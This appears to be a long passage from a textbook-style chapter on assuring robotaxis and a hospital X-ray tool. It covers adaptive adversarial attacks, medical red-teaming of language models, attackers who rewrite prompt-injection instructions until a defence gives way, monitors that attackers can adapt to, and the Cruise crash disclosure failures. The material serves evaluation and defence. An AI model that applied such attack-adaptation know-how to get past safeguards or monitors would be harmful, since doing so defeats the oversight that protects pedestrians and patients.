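Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and a newer type of defence supports their argument. It adds "dummy" classes to a network alongside the real ones. AutoAttack counts a success as soon as any class scores higher than the right one, so it pushes the image towards a dummy class. The system then converts the dummy answer back into the right one, so the attack fails. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that standard attacks severely overestimate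 the robustness of such defences. The robotaxi company should therefore run AutoAttack or something similar as a minimum and also pay someone to study its particular defence.

Privacy tests have had the same fault. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the data. A claim that nobody can recover patients' X-rays from the hospital tool needs adaptive testing too.

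#### Spotting a weak attack in a report

A reader can often find signs of weak testing without rerunning anything.

| What the report shows | Why it is a warning |
|---|---|
| An attack that may change every pixel freely still fails on some images. | It could replace the pedestrian with an empty road, so the search must be faulty. |
| Attacks with full knowledge of the model do worse than attacks without it. | Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the better-informed attack is badly designed. |
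| The success rate is still rising when the attack stops. | More steps would probably find more failures. |
| Every attack is older than the defence. | Nobody may have tried to get round this defence. |
| The report describes the attacks only by name. | Results can change a lot with settings such as the number of steps. |

The company can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a second version of the defence, as similar as possible to the first but with a planted weakness. The testers then run the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find a weakness they know is there, its failure against the real defence is no reason for confidence. An attack that does find the planted weakness may still miss a real one that is harder to find.

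### Reporting the worst results as well as the average

Suppose one attack makes the detector miss 40 of 1,000 wheelchair users, and a second makes it miss a different 40. Each attack succeeds in 4% of cases, but an attacker who picks the better one each time succeeds in 8%. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. This suits the X-ray tool, because an attacker on the hospital network can try several changes to each image. Someone in a printed coat can't change the pattern for every taxi, so the robotaxi company should report each attack's own success rate as well as the combined rate.

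Averages over many attacks can also hide a nearly useless defence. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences meant to protect pedestrian detectors from patches. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch. The table gives some of their average precision scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

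| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 32 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 seconds |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 0.42 seconds |

Zmask nearly doubles the average score, but its score is 6.43 for the worst combination of patch and detector. PAD has almost the same average as NutNet, but a taxi at 40 km/h would travel more than 350 metres while PAD processed one image. Even NAPGuard's delay would add about five metres to the stopping distance. NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but NutNet was best at protecting the people behind them, so counting only the patches a defence finds can lead to choosing the wrong defence.

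These scores are probably too generous, because the patches in the main comparison targeted only the detectors, not the defences. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. The scores are also for people in general, so the robotaxi company would have to repeat the tests for children and for wheelchair users, and publish the lowest score for each group beside the average.

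### From the simulator to the street

In ordinary simulation, engineers choose scenarios or draw them at random, and nearly all the runs are uneventful. A failure search deliberately looks for scenarios in which the system fails. For the taxi, the software might vary when a child steps out, how fast she walks, where a van is parked and how low the sun is. It scores each run by how close the taxi comes to the child, then makes small changes to the runs where it came closest. If only one combination in 100,000 leads to a collision, 1,000 random runs have about a 1% chance of including one, while a search guided by near misses can find one much sooner.

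Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. They report that this made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. To estimate a crash rate from the simulation, testers have to correct for its unusual traffic. If a dangerous manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Testers cannot make this correction for attacks, because the frequency of attacks is unknown.

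#### Faults that a simulator misses

Bloomfield and colleagues compared two ways of testing the TIGARS golf cart. The first was entirely virtual. The simulated lidar ran so slowly that the team limited it to the 30 degrees in front of the cart. The timing also varied between runs, so the tests weren't repeatable. This is a serious problem when engineers rerun old attacks on new software, because a different result may come from the simulator's timing rather than the new software.

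The team then put the real cart on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel with a picture of the back of a car. The detector often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The lidar also failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. Neither fault had appeared in the simulator. The misclassification may not occur on a road, because the panel was a poor imitation of a car, but the other fault was in a sensor that was supposed to make up for the camera's weakness.

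Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors, photographing 30 types from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. The patches became less effective with distance, and average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

Those 540 photographs don't show whether a car would stop. With the braking figures used earlier, the taxi needs about 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If a pattern works only within nine metres, the taxi may detect the person in time and start braking, then stop detecting her as it gets closer. Whether it hits her depends on whether the planner retains the earlier detection. The company therefore has to test the whole car on a track, using moving dummies, including a child and a wheelchair user, that wear the patterns. It should record where the taxi stops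 as well as the detector's output.

An ordinary driving assessment won't replace testing by attack. To assess automated vehicles, British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human learners, according to the Department for Transport. This framework is a sensible way to judge everyday competence, but examiners normally expect the people around the car to behave like road users, not attackers.

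#### Checking the simulator against the track

The sign attacks that succeeded about half the time in published papers rarely worked on commercial cars, so simulated attacks can exaggerate the danger. Simulation can also miss attacks that would work on a real car. The company can measure both errors by running track tests of some attacks that succeeded in simulation and some that failed.

Suppose the testers try 1,000 patterns in simulation and 40 of them work. On the track, 10 of those 40 work. The testers also try a random 40 of the other 960 on the track, and two work. If that sample is typical, about 48 of the 960 would work on the track. A company that tested only the simulator's successes would find 10 dangerous patterns and miss about 48. That estimate is rough because it rests on two patterns, but it would be reason enough to test more of the 960.

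### Red-teaming in a hospital

Red-teaming means asking people to act as attackers or difficult users and look for ways to make a system fail. In medicine the team needs clinicians, because an answer can sound sensible and still be dangerous. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on clinical situations. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias.

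The models in that exercise are now old, and the prompts were designed to provoke inappropriate answers, so 20.1% is not an error rate for everyday use. A more lasting result is that newer models gave inappropriate answers to 21.5% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. A hospital should therefore rerun the prompts that a model passed as well as those it failed.

Red teams also have to adapt their attacks to the defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a fixed set of hidden instructions gives only a baseline, since an attacker who knows the defence will keep rewriting the instruction until it works. The number of attempts can also be misleading. The 594 attacks in Clusmann and colleagues' cancer study used images from only 18 patients.

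For the X-ray tool, the team could test a copy of the department's system on old images, so that no patient's place in the real queue changes. A security engineer alters images of collapsed lungs, a technician suggests changes that staff could make unnoticed, and radiologists work through the resulting list. Suppose the model ranks 30 of 50 altered images too low, but radiologists still see 28 of those 30 in time because of the separate two-hour limit. Although the model failed badly, the whole system would have kept all but two patients within the limit. The team should then try to stop the clock that enforces the limit, since a real attacker might do the same.

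### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose the detector finds the person in all of *n* independent tests. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 tests and no misses, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, as it was for 300 successful proofs. With a single miss, a 1% bound would require about 473 tests.

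The company needs 300 clean tests for each group, not 300 in total. If it tests five groups and the true rate is exactly 1% for all of them, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Requiring 99% confidence for each group reduces this to about 5%, but takes around 460 clean tests per group.

#### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that the tests and future cases are random samples from the same collection, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible patterns for a coat and one of them always hides the wearer. A company that tests 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker who can search efficiently, for example by following the gradient of a similar public model, may find it within days and then use it every time.

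The attacker can also retry, and a 1% chance of success per independent attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. To keep the total chance below 1%, the company would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt, and showing this would take roughly 30,000 tests with no successful attack. Attempts may not be independent, since a pattern that fails completely today will probably fail tomorrow, but an attacker can change the pattern each time.

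A better approach is to count a complete attack as one test. For each of 300 encounters with wheelchair users, the testers use the full budget the threat model allows to look for a pattern that works. If they fail every time, the company can claim that this method of attack, with this budget, would fail in at least 99% of similar encounters, but the claim doesn't cover cleverer methods.

Testing against a variety of people is much more expensive. If ten independent teams each spend a month and £2,000 and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is 26%. Few companies could afford the 300 teams needed to lower that bound to 1%, so they have to combine these tests with other evidence, such as proofs for small changes and a limit on how many attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

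### What accident-free miles can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles driven. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

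Waymo now has a much larger fleet, with nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In a post dated 24 September, Waymo (2026) reported results through June for 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small to detect a difference.

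It does report injury crashes by type of road user. The table compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crash involving injury to someone and a | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance alone can't explain these differences. If 93 is an accurate figure for the expected number of pedestrian crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%. Waymo increases the human figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be 89%. In *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how they matched the human figures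 to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place.

The data come from Waymo, but an outside study supports the same conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't disclose their driverless mileage.

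Infobae also reports the objection that the comparison is between cars with modern sensors and a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mainly show the value of automatic braking. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This largely answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall figures can obscure unusual cases.

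#### Small groups and new software

The published figures don't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. Suppose children account for a tenth of the expected pedestrian crashes, or 9.3, and for two of the seven that happened. The reduction for children could then be anywhere from about 22% to 97%. If wheelchair users account for 1% of the expected crashes, the expected number is 0.93. Even if no Waymo car had injured a wheelchair user, the upper bound would be 3/0.93, so the data couldn't rule out that the cars were three times as dangerous to them as human drivers.

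Waymo also combines miles from many software versions. The total fairly represents the service's record, but a new detector could have a fault that no earlier one had. Waymo uses the mileage to check its safety case after deployment and relies on other evidence to decide whether a release is safe enough.

#### Miles without attackers

Crash data are weaker still as evidence about deliberate attacks. Suppose somebody tries a pattern against a taxi once per billion miles, and it works every time. The expected number of attacks in 271.3 million miles is 0.27, so there is a 76% chance that the record contains none. If someone then published the pattern online, attempts could become daily, and the company would have had no warning from the earlier mileage.

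## Keeping the claims true after deployment

A robotaxi's past mileage cannot be used to predict a new attack, so the vehicle has to detect problems while driving. Streets, patients, scanners and software also change after approval. The UN driving rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service. In the assurance case, manufacturers have to state what they will monitor and what they will do when a claim stops being true.

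### Monitors and simpler controllers

A runtime monitor on the taxi might compare the camera with the lidar, check that a person doesn't vanish between frames, or check that the rain is no heavier than the operational design domain allows. Each check can detect a mismatch, but none can give the right answer.

A well-known way to act on such a warning is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally drives the car. A simple controller can do much less, perhaps only brake in a straight line, but engineers can prove that it does this correctly. A switch transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. The safety claim then depends on the switch and the simple controller, so engineers can change the complex one without redoing that proof.

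The switch must act early enough for the taxi to stop. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the taxi needs 14.4 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the switch checks the road every 0.1 seconds, the taxi may travel another 1.1 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over when 15.5 metres of free road remain. The switch also needs its own way to measure that distance, because if it relies on the camera that a printed pattern has fooled, it will make the same mistake as the detector.

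### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one million encounters include 10 attacks, and that a monitor catches 95% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal encounters. It would produce 9 or 10 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

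A second, independent check can help. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 10 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones remain per million encounters, but the average number of missed attacks rises from 0.5 to about 1.5. The 95% detection rate will probably not last, because attackers can adapt to the monitor. Someone who only wants to disrupt the fleet could also set off the alarm on purpose.

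If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, drivers and cyclists behind the taxi bear much of the risk from 1,000 needless stops. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), recalled 1,200 robotaxis over sudden braking in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. A gentler design would slow the taxi on a weak alarm and brake hard only when two sensors agree.

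The monitor may also raise far more false alarms for some people than for others, which the overall rate of 0.1% doesn't show. Suppose wheelchair users account for 10,000 of the million encounters, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of them because their outlines are unusual. Those encounters produce 200 of the 1,000 false alarms. The other 800 come from 990,000 encounters, a rate of about 0.08%, so taxis brake needlessly for wheelchair users about 25 times as often as for other people.

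In the hospital, a monitor that rejects an X-ray may withhold its ranking. If the image then drops to the bottom of the list, the monitor causes the delay that the tool was meant to prevent. Sending every rejected image to the top would push other patients down and let an attacker move a chosen patient up. A reasonable compromise is to leave the image in order of arrival and keep the two-hour limit. At five minutes each, 1,000 false alarms would also take up 83 hours of radiologists' time, and staff who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 will start to dismiss alarms.

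### The Cruise crash of October 2023

#### What the car did

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software tracked her as she stopped in front of the Nissan, but it didn't account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. She re-entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have avoided her if it had braked at once, but it sent its brake command half a second later and hit her at about 30 km/h.

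The car stopped with her underneath, then moved off a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. Her legs made a wheel slip, which triggered a check that stopped the car. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The pullover was a fallback meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for what Koopman points out is only a stable stop, which need not carry the least risk. The engineering analysis found no hardware or software failure, so tests of each part against its specification might have found nothing wrong. The design lacked a requirement to stay still after a collision until somebody had established where the person was. The wheel-slip check limited the harm even though no part of the system had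 recognised a person under the car, which is a good argument for monitors that detect physical symptoms.

Staying still can also cause harm, because a stopped car can block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from its remote staff before moving again. The staff connected only after the pullover had begun.

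#### What the company told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials, and filed the resulting report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. The staff in those meetings planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the four meetings, including those with the federal regulator NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the fourth, the video played without trouble, and when city officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, Cruise's staff said that it had.

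The first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the 10-day report stated that there were no updates. Only the 30-day report, filed after GM had pressed for a fuller account, included the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first afternoon, but the DMV had to wait ten days for it. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video and told them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. It was still giving them this incomplete account that first afternoon, when its leaders already knew about the dragging.

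Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. The firm did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). No court tested either account at trial, and companies can settle for reasons other than guilt. Still, Cruise's admission goes well beyond what the report it commissioned found.

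#### What followed

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 driving systems for a software fix and cut its workforce by 24%. It paid the utilities regulator $112,500, the maximum penalty for withholding information for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman.

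In December 2024, GM stopped funding the Cruise robotaxi business. Fortune (2024) reports that GM cited growing competition and the time and cost of expanding, so it isn't clear how much the crash contributed. Losing the permit almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the fines did.

#### Transparency as an ethical requirement

Porter and colleagues want information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. Cruise's first written report was insufficient, its statement to journalists was false, and its video was unclear because it froze. Cruise put most of its effort into showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. That mattered for deciding who was to blame, but regulators also needed to know whether other Cruise cars might drag someone.

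The failure also undermines the consent that regulators give on pedestrians' behalf, because that consent means little unless the regulator knows what the cars do. Until the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, it was unknowingly allowing cars with a dangerous flaw on the streets.

The robotaxi company can turn transparency into testable claims. One might be that every regulator receives a written account of everything the car did until its final stop within 24 hours of any injury. Another might be that anyone who received an incomplete account also receives the correction. The company can test both in a drill with an invented crash. A drill at Cruise might have revealed that the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m. but that the system notified nobody until 6:28 a.m. It might also have shown that staff would abandon the incident playbook, which one employee described as "too manually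 intensive". According to the report Cruise filed, no single person was responsible for full disclosure, so the robotaxi company should name one in the assurance case.

### Watching each group in service

A car in service can't flag the people its detector misses, but engineers can look for late detections. When the detector first reports someone at 12 metres, engineers can check whether that person was already visible in the recording at 30 metres. This check leaves out people the detector never found, so staff also need to label a random sample of footage. Checking is easier at the hospital because a radiologist eventually reads every image. Each month, the hospital can compare those readings with the tool's rankings, separately for patients with and without pacemakers. Some radiologists should read the images without seeing the rankings, because the rankings might influence their judgement.

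Slow changes are hard to notice in small groups. Suppose the taxis meet 400 wheelchair users a month and detect 1% of them late, an average of four. The company investigates any month with 10 or more late detections, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If an update doubles the rate, each month has only about a 28% chance of triggering an investigation. Over six months, the expected total would be 48 instead of 24, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The company should therefore track running totals as well as monthly ones. It should also count trips by wheelchair users, because a fall in complaints may mean that they have stopped using the service.

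#### The cost in privacy

To count late detections of wheelchair users, the company has to record who appears to be disabled, usually without asking them. Even a table of counts can identify someone if only one wheelchair user crosses a certain street each morning. Others, including insurers, may also want the footage. Mondaq's commentary for insurers, *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026), describes access to vehicle data as one of their most significant issues.

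The car could sort people into groups itself and upload only the totals, but its software might miss the same people that the detector misses. A better plan is to combine those totals with a small sample of footage that a separate team labels and then deletes. Paid volunteers, including wheelchair users, could supply more detailed data with their consent. Their results may not represent everyone, since volunteers know they are taking part in a test.

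#### When a group is too small to measure

If a hospital sees 30 urgent patients a year with a rare lung disease and the tool ranks all 30 high, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Ten hospitals with the same software could pool 300 such cases in a year, and if the tool ranked them all high, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to 1%. The cases have to be comparable, since a different scanner could change the miss rate.

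Statisticians can also estimate a small group's rate by borrowing information from larger groups. This steadies the estimate but pulls it towards the average, so it can hide the difference the hospital is looking for. Where pooling isn't possible, the assurance case should state that the group's rate is unknown. The hospital can then investigate each miss and send these patients' images straight to a radiologist. The robotaxi company can run track tests with the help of wheelchair users and program its cars to leave more room around anyone the software can't classify.

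### How updates can invalidate the case

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the vehicle's approval depends on, or any other system needed for safe driving. If the update changes an approved feature, the authority may have to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, and a vehicle must return to its earlier software or a safe state if an update fails. The regulation doesn't require separate results for each group of road users, so the manufacturer has to add those to its own release procedure.

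American device law lets the regulator approve some changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for changes that follow the authorised plan. For the X-ray tool, the plan might allow yearly retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that sensitivity stays above 90% for patients with and without pacemakers. It wouldn't allow the manufacturer to add children's X-rays, because that would change the tool's intended use. The plan should also require fresh test images each year, because a version chosen for its score on the old ones may have scored well partly by luck.

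Habli and colleagues link the parts of their argument, so a change in one part can affect the others. The table shows how this applies to five changes.

| Change | Parts of the case to reopen |
|---|---|
| Security patch that isn't meant to alter results | Identity of the installed software, timing, and a comparison of old and new outputs; the group results can stand if the outputs match |
| Retrained model | Data, results for each group, attack tests, mathematical proofs, monitor settings, and the entries that affected groups agreed to |
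| New alarm threshold | Missed attacks and false alarms for each group, and staff workload |
| New district or scanner | Operational design domain, list of affected groups, and whether the test data still represent them |
| Newly published attack, with no change to the product | Threat model and every claim that depends on it |

A patch can have side effects even if it doesn't change the model. Suppose a patch encrypts the taxi's camera feed and delays each image by 0.2 seconds. At 40 km/h, the taxi travels another 2.2 metres before braking, so its stopping distance rises from 14.4 to 16.6 metres. The FDA generally doesn't require a new submission for a change that strengthens a medical device's cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, but the manufacturer needs evidence that there is no other effect.

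Fully retesting a security patch may take weeks while attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The company could install the patch quickly and lower the taxis' speed until the tests are complete. It could also start with a few taxis, but then the people in one district would bear the early risk, and always starting in the same poor district would be unfair.

### Checking that a repair worked

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. But most of the reported incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. In an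 assurance case, each new incident would be a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim that the update was adequate.

The timing of the incidents alone doesn't prove that the update failed. If 20 incidents happened in the four months before an update and 30 in the year after it, most came afterwards even though the monthly rate fell by half. To judge whether the update worked, the company would need to compare the number of incidents per bus its cars met before and after it. Even a halved rate might be unacceptable, because the people at risk are children getting on and off the bus.

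Another option is to narrow the claim. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. In November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and California barred its cars from freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States while it worked on a fix, and said these incidents had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

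Recent cases in medicine and aviation involved conventional software faults, but their lessons apply to AI systems too. In January 2025, the FDA publicised a recall of a Philips heart-monitoring service that had failed to send some patients' dangerous heart rhythms to technicians for review. The problem had lasted for two years, and the FDA had reports of 109 injuries and two deaths. A technician who receives no alert can't tell whether the patient is healthy or the alert failed to arrive. The hospital with the X-ray tool could guard against this by adding a dummy urgent image to the queue every day and checking that it reaches the top.

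In October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which for most meant reverting to an earlier version of the software. A robotaxi company may also need to revert, so it should keep its old detector and the evidence for it. But the old detector may be vulnerable to an attack that the new one was trained to resist, so the company has to test it against the current threat model before redeploying it.

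## Judging an assurance case

After each recall, update or new attack, someone outside the development team has to reassess part of the assurance case and decide whether the argument still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that assessors review the case rather than rebuild it, sometimes commission their own analyses, and may write their own statement of the verdict. A reviewer with a few days to read several hundred pages should look first for faults that more evidence can't fix.

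### An order of reading

The reviewer starts by comparing the top claim and its context with the pending decision. Often the two don't match. The robotaxi company's case may cover version 4.1 of the detector in one city centre, while its permit application covers version 4.3 and two suburbs. The reviewer can find this mismatch by checking the case against the release notes and the service map. Mismatches are harder to spot in software from outside suppliers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company can update without notice. A hospital could therefore hold a sound case for a model it no longer runs.

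The reviewer should next list the affected groups before reading the company's list, because companies tend to list the groups they have data on. Adding up the rows of a table sometimes reveals an omission. If a table reports 10,000 pedestrians but the rows for adults, children and wheelchair users add up to 9,400, 600 people have no row. They may be the people the labellers couldn't classify, and a detector may also detect them less reliably.

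Third, the reviewer should read the threat model. A common fault is to test a fairness claim only without an attacker. The company reports miss rates for each group on the ordinary test set, but only a single average for everyone under attack. The reviewer should look for one table that breaks down miss rates by both group and attack. If there isn't one, the fairness claim covers normal operation only, and the company has to say so in the claim.

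The reviewer then looks for the weakest inference by asking, at each step of the argument, whether the parent claim could be false even if everything beneath it were true. A typical fault is a certificate for a change that no attacker would use, as when a company cites a proof about tiny changes in brightness as protection against a printed coat. The reviewer can spot this fault by comparing units, since the threat model is stated in centimetres of cloth and the certificate in brightness levels.

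Only then does the reviewer turn to the evidence, and ask whether the result would have been different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring this, for example with a formula from the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log( P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) )

Here *E* is the test result and *C* is the claim. Suppose an attack always fails against a robust detector, but also fails against 90% of vulnerable ones. The ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so a reviewer who was 50% confident in the claim should become only 53% confident. If the attack fails against 5% of vulnerable detectors, the ratio is 20 and confidence rises to 95%. The signs of weak attacks in test reports help the reviewer estimate how often the attack fails against vulnerable detectors.

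The last step is to find out what would change the verdict. In a poor case nothing would, because the monitoring plan has plenty of charts but no limit at which the taxis stop running. The reviewer's verdict needs such a limit too. For example, the reviewer might accept the case only for daylight driving, and state that the acceptance lapses if a printed pattern hides one person from a taxi in service.

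### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Reviewers can record their doubts as defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false, such as a video of a taxi failing to react to a wheelchair user in a patterned coat. The company then has to change the car or the claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that every test used the same model of wheelchair, and the remedy is more testing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, as with the irrelevant certificate, and the company has to repair the argument.

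Eliminative argumentation builds a whole case out of defeaters. The analyst starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons that might be true, and tries to refute each one. The result depends on how complete the list is. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be wrong.

Some practitioners report progress as the proportion of defeaters resolved, such as "9 out of 10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this figure is not a probability, and that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. A company could turn 9 out of 10 into 99 out of 100 by raising and resolving 90 trivial defeaters, even though the one still unresolved might be the pattern that hides pedestrians.

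#### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method makes the search for defeaters compulsory. They set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and it examines a case from four directions:

- **Logic.** The claims beneath each step must guarantee the parent claim. A "sideclaim" states any condition this depends on, for example that the list of hazards is complete.
- **Probability.** Assessors may estimate how confident they are in each claim, but only after the logic has passed.
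- **Defeaters.** Developers and reviewers look for doubts and record how they resolved each one.
- **Residual doubts.** The developers must show that the doubts they accept pose little risk, even together. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. That requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a neural network. The 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional systems such as flight controls. The robotaxi company could still meet the logical standard by adding the sideclaim "the test images represent the streets". This makes the main uncertainty visible to a reviewer but doesn't reduce it.

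#### Defeater cards

Many defeaters are too vague to act on. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several in published work that amounted to "unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good defeater records, and designed a standard card with fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded.

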